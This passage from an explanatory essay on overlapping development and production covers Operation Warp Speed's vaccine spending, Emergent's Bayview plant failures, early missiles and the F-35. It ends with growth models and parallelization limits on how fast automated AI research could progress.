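| Authorised December 2020 | Pfizer, Moderna | $6.0 billion | 49% |
| Authorised February 2021 | Janssen | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| Authorised July 2022 | Novavax | $1.6 billion | 13% |
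| Never authorised | AstraZeneca, Sanofi/GSK | $3.3 billion | 27% |

About 40% of the money was for vaccines that the FDA authorised 19 months after Pfizer's or not at all. Not all of that was wasted, because other countries used AstraZeneca's vaccine. The government also may not have paid every contract in full. But some money was wasted on vaccines that were authorised. One factory that made Janssen's vaccine had to destroy about half of what it produced.

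### The Emergent factory

That factory was the Bayview plant in Baltimore, where Emergent BioSolutions made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. Congressional staff working for the Democratic majority investigated it. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) gives these figures, in doses that the bulk vaccine would have filled.

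| What happened to the vaccine | Doses' worth |
| --- | --- |
| Destroyed for poor quality, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Destroyed for poor quality after production resumed in August 2021 | 90 million |
| Released by the FDA | 180 million |
| Awaiting further tests in May 2022 | 135 million |

Emergent lost the equivalent of 390 million doses, or 55% of the total. This includes batches that the company abandoned partway through, so much of it was never finished vaccine. The government ended its $628 million contract with Emergent in November 2021, after paying about $330 million. It did not ask for the money back, partly because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine.

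Officials knew about problems at Emergent's Bayview plant before the government awarded the contract on 24 May 2020. On 1 April, BARDA, the government agency that funds emergency medicines, found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking the rules for good manufacturing practice. FDA inspectors reported the same month that Emergent had not trained employees for their particular jobs and that its safeguards against contamination and mix-ups were deficient.

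More warnings followed in June. AstraZeneca and Janssen both audited the plant and found faults, and the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Sean Kirk, Emergent's head of manufacturing, privately called it "a huge understatement" to say that the company's quality systems had room to improve. He said he had been warning senior executives for a few years. In July the government added $30 million to the contract, and Emergent began commercial production for AstraZeneca before it had fixed all the faults.

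By the end of November, microbes had contaminated seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. In December, Janssen lost about 30 million doses' worth of vaccine to contamination and equipment failure. In March 2021, tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's. The government stopped production in April, and Emergent did not resume work for Janssen until August.

Some of these losses were a normal result of starting early. Spare vaccine factories were scarce in the spring of 2020, and new production lines often have trouble. But the losses at Bayview were largely due to faults that inspectors had already reported, and had little to do with the trials.

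The government could reasonably have hired Emergent anyway but watched it much more closely. AstraZeneca sent teams to deal with the contamination in November, after batches had failed, but it could have sent them in the summer. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, told the investigators "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough.

Officials also undermined the programme's portfolio by relying on one plant for both viral vector vaccines. Poor cleaning there could ruin either vaccine, and each could contaminate the other.

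The FDA released Bayview's vaccine only after tests found it safe, so the known losses were money and doses. But shortly before FDA inspectors toured the plant in February 2021, Emergent employees removed tags warning of a possible quality problem from two containers of Janssen's vaccine, then put them back that evening. As in the Cutter incident, regulators needed to know about problems inside the factory to judge it properly.

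### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Steele, Couture and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons*, estimated that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths (range 175,000 to 305,000) among American adults from December 2020 to September 2021. For each month, state and age group, they estimated the risk of death among people still susceptible to infection. They then applied that risk to the larger number who would have been susceptible without vaccines, and subtracted the actual deaths.

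The estimate is conservative in two ways. It counts only people protected by their own vaccination, not those who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. It also assumes vaccines prevented deaths only by preventing infections, although they made infections less severe too.

Other methods produce very different estimates. Steele and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues, which estimated that vaccination had prevented about 139,000 deaths by 9 May 2021 (range 13,000 to 266,000). Steele and colleagues' own method gave only about 27,000 by around that time. In their estimates, much of the benefit came later. Among people aged 65 or over, vaccination prevented 6 deaths per 100,000 in March 2021 and 96 in August, when the Delta variant was spreading.

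D’Souza and colleagues value the 235,000 lives at $2.7 trillion, using an official figure of $11.3 million per death prevented. Figures like this reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $113 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.3 million to prevent one death.

However, the $2.7 trillion is the value of having vaccines rather than none. Americans would probably have had some vaccine by September 2021 without Warp Speed, so the programme's benefit is only the value of having vaccines sooner and in greater supply. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* comes closer to measuring that benefit. It found that vaccinating at half the actual daily rate would have led to about 77,000 more American deaths (range 48,000 to 105,000) by the end of June 2021.

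### What three months were worth

In the best-known estimate of the value of starting manufacture early, *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) put the benefit to the United States at $390 billion. They compared vaccinating 37.5 million people a month from 1 January 2021 with vaccinating at the same rate from 1 April. The $390 billion is the harm that the pandemic would have done in the three months between the two start dates.

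Ahuja and colleagues assumed the three-month delay rather than measuring it. In *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) call three months a "very ambitious timeline" for expanding production after approval, so they may have underestimated the delay. Gary Disbrow estimated that waiting for final trial results would have held up manufacturing by six to eight months, which also suggests a longer delay.

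The value of each month is uncertain too. The $390 billion implies harm of $130 billion a month, or about $4.3 billion a day. This is far below the $26 billion a day that D'Souza and colleagues cite, for two main reasons. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that better treatments and other measures would already have halved the harm by the time vaccines arrived, which they later thought too optimistic. They also valued a death at about $1 million rather than $11.3 million. They calculated this by multiplying $7 million by 10/71, because they assumed that a typical Covid victim lost 10 years out of a life expectancy of 71.

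Other assumptions make the estimate too high. In the model, all the harm ends once 70% of people have had the vaccine, but Covid went on spreading among vaccinated people. About a third of the capacity in the American figure was for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the country never used. The later schedule also assumes that no company would have built capacity early without government money, but Pfizer did.

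Still, the programme would have been worthwhile even if it had saved much less than three months. At an estimated harm of $4.3 billion a day, bringing the same vaccination schedule forward by about four days would have covered a cost of $18 billion, and seven days would have covered $30 billion. If the true harm was half the estimate, the programme would have needed to save between one and two weeks.

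### Whether to buy twice as much

Ahuja and colleagues concluded that governments should have spent much more. Their table compares the capacity countries had bought with the capacity they should have bought according to the model. A course is all the doses one person needs.

| | Annual capacity of successful vaccines | Benefit compared with no early capacity | 70% vaccinated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
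| US, actual | 0.45 billion courses | $390 billion | July 2021 |
| US, recommended | 1.05 billion courses | $557 billion | March 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 billion courses | $1.6 trillion | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 billion courses | $2.7 trillion | October 2021 |

With more than twice the vaccine production capacity, the United States would have gained another $167 billion. The recommended plan assumes that the capacity to make one course a year costs $20. At that price, the government would have backed 18 candidates for about $73 billion, which is $55 billion more than the usual estimate of Warp Speed's spending. The extra benefit would have been about three times the extra cost.

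The gains from spending more shrink quickly. If capacity costs only $10 a course, the model's best plan for the United States is to back 27 candidates, at a cost of about $56 billion. Half that budget would provide 84% of the benefit. The other $28 billion would be worth about $48 billion on average, so it would still pay for itself, but with little room for error.

The extra money might also have bought less capacity than the model assumes. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that if suppliers expanded by only 1% for every 3% increase in price, and every country tried to buy its recommended amount, the price would have risen to about $40 a course. The shortages of managers, bags and chemicals in 2020 suggest that supply was hard to expand quickly, although the companies ended the year with capacity above early forecasts.

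The model also predicted several failures among the leading vaccine candidates, and fewer occurred. When Ahuja and colleagues halved each candidate's probability of failure, the cost of the best American plan fell from $56 billion to about $40 billion, still more than Warp Speed spent. One of the economists wrote in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), that they met "sticker shock" from governments everywhere they went.

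### Was AstraZeneca a bad bet?

A vaccine that the FDA never authorised may still have been a good purchase at the time. AstraZeneca's contract was worth $1.2 billion. Once the vaccine had reached phase 3, the model gave it a 28.8% chance of success. Under the rule for starting a stage early, the time saved had to be worth more than

$1.2 billion × 0.712 / 0.288 = $3 billion

AstraZeneca was to supply about a third of the capacity behind the $390 billion estimate, so its proportional share of the benefit would be $130 billion. Its doses would have been worth less if other vaccines had already succeeded, but even a tenth of that share would be $13 billion, more than four times the threshold.

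The contract came before phase 3, when the odds of success were lower. In the model, a viral vector vaccine in phase 1 has a 13.2% chance of success, which raises the threshold to $7.9 billion, but the contract still looks like a good bet. The calculation also overstates the loss because it counts the whole $1.2 billion, when some of it paid for trials and some of the doses were useful abroad.

### Why spending too little was the costlier mistake

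D'Souza and colleagues explain the case for generous spending by adding the government's spending to the expected harm from the pandemic. Each extra billion dollars of spending adds a billion to this total, but when the budget is small, it can reduce the expected harm by far more because it makes a timely vaccine more likely. A government that spends more than the best budget wastes the excess, while one that spends far too little may go without a vaccine for months.

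At a cost of $4.3 billion for each day of delay, cutting $1 billion from the programme would have paid off only if it delayed vaccination by less than about five and a half hours. Officials could not have predicted a budget cut's effect that precisely, so it made sense to err on the side of spending more.

The argument applies to the size of the budget and does not justify every purchase. D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell generous spending from overspending, and in their slides on the programme they list weaker checks on waste and fraud among the drawbacks of moving fast. At Bayview, the argument supports spending more on supervision. A few dozen experienced inspectors and cleaners would have cost very little compared with the vaccine that Emergent had to destroy.

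### Would the vaccines have come anyway?

Pfizer won authorisation first without taking development money, which is the best reason to doubt that Warp Speed made much difference. Americans would therefore probably have received their first doses at about the same time if the government had not paid for any company's trials or factories.

However, Pfizer's experience does not show what would have happened without any programme, because the company began phase 3 with the government's advance order already signed. Ahuja and colleagues doubt that advance orders made investment much more profitable, since the prices were close to the expected cost. But the orders did make investment safer. In earlier disease scares, governments had promised money and then lost interest when the threat faded, leaving companies with the losses.

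Pfizer also could not supply enough vaccine alone. It had expected to deliver 40 million doses in 2020 but delivered only half that, and it argued that earlier investment in its supply chain would have helped it expand faster. Moderna, the other main supplier, relied heavily on government money. The Institute for Progress claims that companies would have invested more slowly without the government's guarantees. This is plausible, especially for Moderna, but the Institute does not estimate how much more slowly.

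Without the programme, Pfizer might have delivered just as much while the other companies were so late that vaccination went at half the pace. A rough estimate is that, in that case, about 77,000 more Americans would have died by the end of June 2021. Even at the lower value of about $1 million per death, preventing those deaths was worth $76 billion, or two and a half times the highest estimate of the programme's cost.

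The true effect may have been smaller. Without the programme, Moderna might have found private investors or another government to pay, and lost only a few weeks. Pfizer might have expanded faster without competitors for its supplies. But if preventing a death is valued at $1 million, the programme would have covered a $30 billion cost by preventing about 30,000 deaths, without counting any benefit to the economy. At the official value of $11.3 million, it would have needed to prevent fewer than 3,000. The finding that the programme was worth its cost therefore does not depend on placing a very high value on each life, although the trillion-dollar estimates do.

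### The limits on copying the programme

Warp Speed's success led to calls for similar programmes to tackle other problems, including Alzheimer's disease. D'Souza and colleagues think a problem suits this approach if it is nationally important and urgent, needs unusual coordination, has a well-defined technical goal, and offers companies too little profit. The Institute for Progress warns that the costs would exceed the benefits for most problems.

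The Covid vaccine met the last condition because companies could charge only a tiny fraction of what it was worth. *Market design to accelerate COVID 19 vaccine supply* (2021) estimates the worldwide benefit at over $5,800 for each course of annual capacity, while the United States paid at most about $40 a course. By contrast, an effective Alzheimer's drug would earn its maker a fortune without government help, because the disease is not infectious and most of the benefit would go to patients and their families, who would be willing to pay for it.

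The science is also less advanced. The US Defense Department and NASA rate a technology's readiness from 1 (basic research) to 9 (already in use). D'Souza and colleagues put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. Alzheimer's and cancer research may still need basic discoveries, which crash programmes rarely produce. If a drug has only a 5% chance of success, the months saved by building its factory early must be worth at least 19 times the money at risk.

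D'Souza and colleagues add that Alzheimer's is less urgent because new cases arrive steadily. This argument is weaker, because if a treatment works, each month of delay still harms the people who would have received it that month. A month's delay did society much more harm during Covid, though, because the pandemic also closed schools and businesses. D'Souza and colleagues do think Alzheimer's research could borrow parts of Warp Speed, such as faster recruitment for trials and public money for approaches that companies neglect.

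They think removing carbon dioxide from the air is a better candidate for a full programme. Private demand is low because the buyer gets almost none of the benefit, and the government could set a clear target, such as removing a billion tons a year for less than $100 a ton.

Warp Speed's work on Covid treatments had mixed results, despite facing the same emergency as the vaccine effort and using many of the same methods. The programme backed several antibody drugs and paid for large-scale production before trials had finished, but the virus soon evolved, which made the drugs less effective. The treatment effort also had less money and looser management than the vaccine effort.

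The cooperation behind the vaccines did not last long either. Agencies and companies had made exceptions to their usual rules because they expected the emergency to be short. Slaoui left in February 2021, and the programme soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedures. D'Souza and colleagues report that it then struggled to coordinate work on vaccines for new variants.

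## Building weapons before testing is finished: missiles, the F-35 and the statistics

Operation Warp Speed kept its vaccines in storage until the trials were over. The US armed forces have often gone further and put missiles and aircraft into service while engineers were still testing them. When the tests revealed faults, mechanics had to fix the weapons already built.

### Atlas, Titan and their bases

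In 1954 the Air Force assigned General Schriever to build a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union, preferably before the Soviets had one that could reach America. The Air Force ordered the Atlas missile from Convair, an aircraft company, in January 1955. That October it ordered a second missile, Titan, from Martin, partly as insurance. Atlas had a steel skin so thin that it needed gas pressure inside to hold its shape, while Titan had an ordinary rigid body, so the two were less likely to fail for the same reason.

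Schriever also overlapped the stages. The first Atlas flight, in June 1957, lasted less than a minute. No Atlas covered its full range until November 1958, and by then the Air Force was already building launch sites. In the passage quoted by Acquisition Talk, Lenfle and Loch group the first ballistic missiles with the Manhattan Project as work that combined parallel trials with trial and error.

The first Atlas missiles went on duty in the autumn of 1959, less than five years after the contract. Titan took six and a half years and entered service in April 1962. Thor, a shorter-range missile, took only three and a half, from December 1955 to June 1959, according to *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the expected time from the start of a major programme to its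 first usable weapons at just over 12 years, although modern weapons are much more complicated.

This speed caused problems at the bases. Engineers kept changing the missiles, so builders had to keep altering the launch sites. Three versions of Atlas went into service in about three years, and they needed different kinds of launch site. The early missiles were also unreliable. Several launches by Air Force crews failed in 1960, and explosions during fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos in 1963 and 1964. By the end of 1965 the Air Force had retired Atlas and the first model of Titan as weapons, because it had better missiles to replace them.

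It is hard to say whether the hurry was worthwhile. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. As with swine flu, the threat turned out to be smaller than the sponsor, in this case the Air Force, had feared, but nobody could have known that in 1955. Titan was not needed as insurance, since Atlas worked and was ready two and a half years earlier.

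Schriever's claim that the quickest approach was also the cheapest came out of this programme. Scherer thought he meant overheads, which are large in missile work because the Air Force must pay for engineers, contractors and test ranges every month until the missile is ready. Suppose these cost $30 million a month and building the bases early saves 18 months. The programme then saves $540 million in overheads, and the fast plan is cheaper if altering the bases and missiles costs less than that. Nobody built Atlas slowly for comparison, so the claim remains untested even for Schriever's own missiles.

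### How the F-35 went into production

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and for allied countries. Production began in 2006. The last major test before full-rate production is initial operational testing, in which military crews use a weapon under realistic conditions. *F-35 Lightning II*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the F-35 did not complete this testing until September 2023 and that the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed had delivered more than 900 aircraft.

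Most of the retrofits began with ordinary discoveries. Engineers test an airframe's durability by loading it repeatedly to simulate years of flying. If a part cracks before the 8,000 flight hours the contract requires, they redesign it. Lockheed can build the new part into future aircraft, but mechanics have to replace or strengthen the old one in every aircraft already delivered. The bill therefore depends on how many aircraft exist when the crack appears. If a repair costs $1 million per aircraft and Lockheed is building 153 a year, the number it was recently supposed to deliver, finding the crack a year later adds $153 million.

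The overlap can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) reported that development testing was unfinished and running late because of software problems. If tests slip and the production line keeps going, the services end up with more untested aircraft than they planned.

Lockheed can ask permission to deliver aircraft that do not fully meet the contract. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the programme had recorded 830 different departures from the contract by March 2025, and 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Parts had cracked or corroded early, come loose, or not worked as intended. Officials said this was largely because they had chosen to develop and produce the F-35 at the same time. They also said most of the problems were low risk, but could not provide supporting data because the details were scattered across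 hundreds of documents.

Overlap did give the services aircraft much sooner. The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation news site, describes extensive use of the F-35 that year in operations against Venezuela and Iran. If Lockheed had not started production until operational testing ended in 2023, few, if any, F-35s would have been ready.

### Two billion dollars out of a hundred

In April 2016, the Pentagon estimated that concurrency had cost the basic F-35 programme nearly $2 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says* reports this figure alongside the programme's total cost growth, which GAO then put at $104 billion, or 45% more than the original estimate. Concurrency therefore directly explained less than 2% of the growth. (Inside Defense gives a figure of $1.76 billion, which is probably the same estimate before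 rounding.)

The estimate covers only one kind of cost, so overlap may deserve more of the blame than the small share this suggests. Drew reports in Flightglobal that the previous year's estimate, $1.69 billion, was the expected cost of retrofitting hundreds of early F-35s to fix problems found in development and testing. Of that, $1.19 billion was for known faults and $500 million was for faults that officials expected to find later. Such an estimate leaves out disruption on the production line and the time that aircraft spend unable to do their job.

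The retrofit bill also falls if the services decide not to fix something. In 2017 the head of the F-35 programme was considering leaving 108 early aircraft without the upgrade to full combat capability, because paying for it would have threatened plans to buy new ones faster. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, counts the whole price of these aircraft, which exaggerates the loss because pilots can train in an aircraft that is not fit for combat. Still, if the Air Force had abandoned the upgrade, the official cost of concurrency would have fallen even though more money would have been wasted.

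Even a complete estimate would probably leave much of the growth unexplained. This table gives GAO's figures for the programme's expected cost, in billions of dollars unadjusted for inflation.

| | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | $34.4 | $55.2 | $87.4 |
| Procurement | $196.6 | $335.7 | $393.8 |
| Military construction | $2.0 | $4.8 | $4.0 |
| Total | $233.0 | $395.7 | $485.2 |

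Almost two-thirds of the increase had appeared by March 2012, when Lockheed had delivered only a few dozen aircraft. Retrofits to so few cannot have cost much. Most of the increase was in the expected price of aircraft Lockheed had not yet built. Some causes also predate production. In 2004, two years before production began, engineers found that the Marine Corps version was too heavy and had to redesign it. Officials attribute much of the latest increase to a more ambitious upgrade, so part of the money is for a better aircraft than the one the Pentagon priced in 2001.

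GAO nevertheless names concurrency as a major driver of the F-35's cost growth and delays, together with a lack of adequate knowledge about the design. These causes are hard to separate because an immature design would have been expensive to fix on any schedule, and overlap made it more expensive. The $2 billion is best read as a minimum for what overlap cost, and nobody has published a credible maximum.

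### The same overlap again with Technology Refresh 3

The Pentagon had a chance to avoid repeating this with the F-35's next major upgrade, Block 4. In August 2017 GAO warned that the programme planned to request money for the first upgraded aircraft in February 2018, although the new processor they would need might not be ready by then. GAO recommended developing the upgrade in smaller steps and keeping purchases separate from development and testing.

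The new processor became part of Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of computers, memory, displays and software. The processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered fewer than planned, and those arrived late and with faults. The software was also unstable, and test pilots found that the system did not start up reliably. Lockheed kept building aircraft with the new hardware anyway. The programme halted deliveries from July 2023 to July 2024, and as many as 110 aircraft went into storage.

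To resume deliveries, programmers made a cut-down version of the software by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The services accepted the aircraft for training, and the programme held back about $5 million of the price of each one. By the end of September 2025, US forces had received 158 F-35s with TR-3, about a fifth of their fleet, and none of the 158 could be used in combat.

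All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Customers lost about 26,000 days of use to the 2024 delays, equivalent to leaving 72 aircraft idle for a year. An estimate of retrofit costs would not include this lost use. Parts shortages caused some of the delay, but officials named TR-3 as the main reason.

GAO concluded that incentive payments had largely failed to hold the contractors to their schedules. Earlier contracts had let Lockheed earn part of its on-time delivery bonus even when aircraft were up to 60 days late. When officials realised that the company would earn almost none of the bonus on a later group of aircraft, they redirected more than $200 million of it to software laboratories, repairs and test equipment.

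The upgrade also hindered testing of the older aircraft. Engineers had converted most of the development test fleet to TR-3, so the operational testers had to use their own aircraft to help find faults in software for the previous hardware. The programme had planned three versions of one software release and needed at least thirteen. During fiscal year 2025, testers reported 17 deficiencies in that release, many in functions that had worked before. The two overlapping efforts slowed each other down because they needed the same scarce equipment, as the Covid vaccine projects did when they competed for reactor bags.

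Lockheed expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late, and the Pentagon now expects to finish a reduced version of Block 4 in 2031. Mechanics have started retrofitting older aircraft. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) describes the first F-35Bs, the Marine Corps version, that a Navy depot has converted.

The Block 4 upgrade also needs a new radar, which attaches to the nose differently from the old one, so aircraft built for the new radar cannot use the old one while they wait. In June 2026 the programme's director told senators that the Marine Corps had accepted six aircraft without radars (Wolfe, 2026, *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*). The first production batch of the new radar is due in 2028, according to TWZ's *It's Official*. According to Breaking Defense's *US poised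 to accept new F-35s without radars, sources say* (2026), every new American F-35 was expected to arrive without a radar from autumn 2026.

The Air Force plans to spend $133 million retrofitting 14 aircraft with the new radar and later about $1.6 billion retrofitting another 167. The radar retrofits alone would cost about as much as the Pentagon's entire 2016 estimate of concurrency costs, before adjusting for inflation.

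In fiscal year 2025 the average American F-35 could perform all its missions only 25% of the time, down from 38% in 2021, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). A shortage of spare parts is a major cause, but Air Force officials also blamed the 2025 decline partly on accepting aircraft with unfinished software (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *GAO Report*). The Pentagon is still buying the aircraft, and in October 2026 it and Lockheed proposed a ten-year framework for producing and maintaining 850 more American F-35s (Singsit, 2026, *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*).

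### Does overlap predict cost growth or delay?

The F-35 is a single programme, and a notorious one. To find out whether overlap usually causes trouble, Glass compared 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s, including missiles, helicopters, a tank and a fighter. He measured overlap as the share of initial operational testing, by time, that was due to take place after the Pentagon had approved production:

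overlap = (end of testing − production approval) / (end of testing − start of testing)

If testing runs from January to December and the Pentagon approves production at the end of September, the overlap is 25%. The F-35's overlap would be 100%, because production began years before operational testing.

Glass then compared each weapon's unit cost with the original estimate, after removing the effects of inflation forecasts and changes in the number ordered. He measured delay as the slip in the date of first operational use, divided by the time originally planned for development.

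| Overlap | Weapons | Average unit cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of the planned time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

The correlation between overlap and growth in unit cost was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 for delay, which is close to zero, but the figures for the individual weapons give −0.12, meaning that weapons with more overlap tended to have slightly shorter delays.

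The correlation of 0.38 could reflect a large effect. The line that best fits the 14 weapons implies that going from no overlap to complete overlap raises the unit cost by about 145% of the original estimate. But 14 weapons are too few to tell whether the effect is real. Even if overlap had no effect on cost, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five. The high-overlap group's average also depends heavily on Copperhead, a guided artillery shell that ended up costing 527% of its estimate. Without it, that average drops from 288% to 208%, below the medium group's.

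In a larger study in 1977, the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and found no correlation between overlap and whether they met their goals for cost, schedule and performance. The board recommended more overlap. But it did not publish detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not check its result against his own.

On this evidence, overlap may predict somewhat higher costs, and it does not predict delay.

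### What these comparisons cannot measure

The finding on delay is easy to misread because both studies compared programmes with their own plans. For example, a missile with an overlapping schedule of five years might take six, while a similar missile with a sequential schedule of eight years takes exactly eight. The first missile arrives two years sooner, but a study of delays would count its overlap as a failure because it is 20% late. The same problem affects cost, because if planners include expected retrofits in the original estimate, overlap costs money without producing any cost growth.

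Glass suggested that for heavily overlapped programmes the Pentagon should also prepare a plan with little or no overlap, and update it with what engineers learned as they built and tested the weapon. Congress had already required something similar for multiyear contracts. Comparing the two plans would still give only an estimate, but it would measure the overlapped programme against the right alternative.

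Overlap is also not random across programmes. If the Pentagon overlaps the stages mainly when it urgently needs a difficult weapon, that weapon might well have exceeded its budget anyway, and overlap will look worse than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because managers who are confident in a design have more reason to start production early. Glass also lists some less respectable motives. Managers may want to see the weapon delivered before they move to another job, and contractors want the government to commit production money. Few programmes are cancelled once even low-rate production has begun, so anyone who fears cancellation has a reason to start early.

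His sample also excludes the worst failures, because it includes only weapons that reached the troops. The Army's Division Air Defense gun, for example, went into production well before testing was complete. The tests cast doubt on whether it worked, especially at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 after buying 146.

### Why auditors still blame overlap

The Pentagon has repeatedly changed its policy on overlapping development and production in response to its latest bad experience. In the 1960s it encouraged overlap by awarding single contracts for both stages. The C-5 cargo aircraft entered production in 1968 after a shortened development phase. Cracks appeared in the wings in July 1969, six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch. That year David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, concluded that "program after program was in trouble" because production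 had started too soon. He introduced a policy of "fly before buy". By 1977 development was taking longer than ever, and the Defense Science Board wanted to bring back overlap. In the 1980s, after problems with the air defence gun and the B-1B bomber, a commission under Packard recommended a return to testing prototypes first.

GAO also bases its view on cases, including a recent one, the Navy's Constellation frigate. Auditors had urged the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting to build the second ship. In November 2025, after years of design instability, the Navy cut the programme from 20 ships to two.

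Cases like this can show how overlap causes damage, which a correlation cannot, because an auditor can trace a cracked part from the test rig to the repair bill. But auditors have more reason to investigate a programme in trouble than one that went smoothly, and some overlapping programmes succeeded. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant delays or extra cost. The Defense Science Board gave the Polaris submarine, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter as further examples.

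Both sides could be right if the cost of overlap depends on how settled the design is when production starts. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney found something similar for pagers and car doors, where overlap did little harm if the information the second stage needed was settled early in the first. Suppose overlap adds 5% to the cost of a weapon with a settled design and 60% to the cost of one without, and that overlapped programmes are split evenly between the two. The average increase is about 33%. Cost growth in Glass's sample ranged from 18% to 427%, so an average effect of that size would be very hard to detect among 14 weapons. An auditor who examined the programmes with unsettled designs would still find that overlap had raised their costs substantially.

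To test this explanation, someone would have to record how mature each weapon's design was when production began, include cancelled weapons, and compare programmes that overlapped testing and production with similar ones that didn't. GAO has some suggestive evidence. Of 40 programmes that used one of the Pentagon's fast-track procedures between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, and many of those struggled to deliver anything usable. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technologies, reached full-rate production within five years.

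GAO also opposes developing weapons strictly in sequence. Its 2026 assessment criticises the Pentagon's "rigid, sequential processes" as too slow and recommends short, repeated cycles of design, testing and production. Its disagreement with the statistical studies is therefore narrower than it first appears. It objects to committing to large numbers of a weapon while the design is still changing.

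In 1987, Congress barred major weapons from going beyond "low-rate initial production" until they had completed initial operational testing. The F-35 officially remained in low-rate production until March 2024, but by then more than 900 had already left the factory.

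## What buying time with money implies for the speed of AI research

Groves could order more steel and Slaoui could pay for more factories, but neither could copy his best scientists. An AI company might be able to, because once an AI system can do research, the company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, probably rising to many millions within a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a possible loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

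If a company had a hundred times as many researchers, would AI progress a hundred times faster, or would it hit a serial floor?

### How growth models count researchers

Economists have a standard way to allow for crowding in research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, δ their productivity and A the level of technology. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The number λ (lambda) is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and need coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress 1.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it ten times as fast.

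Nobody has measured λ well for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general, and some AI forecasters treat 0.4 as a harsh assumption. The choice of value matters more as the workforce grows.

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up if λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 32 times | 10 times | 6 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times | 40 times |
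| 1 million times | 32,000 times | 1,000 times | 250 times |

λ also helps to determine whether the loop feeds on itself. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency with which they run AI researchers, so that doubling A doubles L. Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. With β at 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

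The formula puts no ceiling on the speed of research, however small λ is. At λ = 0.5, it implies that a company with 2.8 billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. The growth models have no equivalent of the crash duration, the minimum time that Kelley and Walker's construction schedules set for every job.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is a serious omission. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production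 line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example he gives is software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and tools that can keep 10,000 busy. If λ is 0.5, hiring another 9,000 makes progress about three times as fast. Hiring a million more after that has no further effect until the tools improve.

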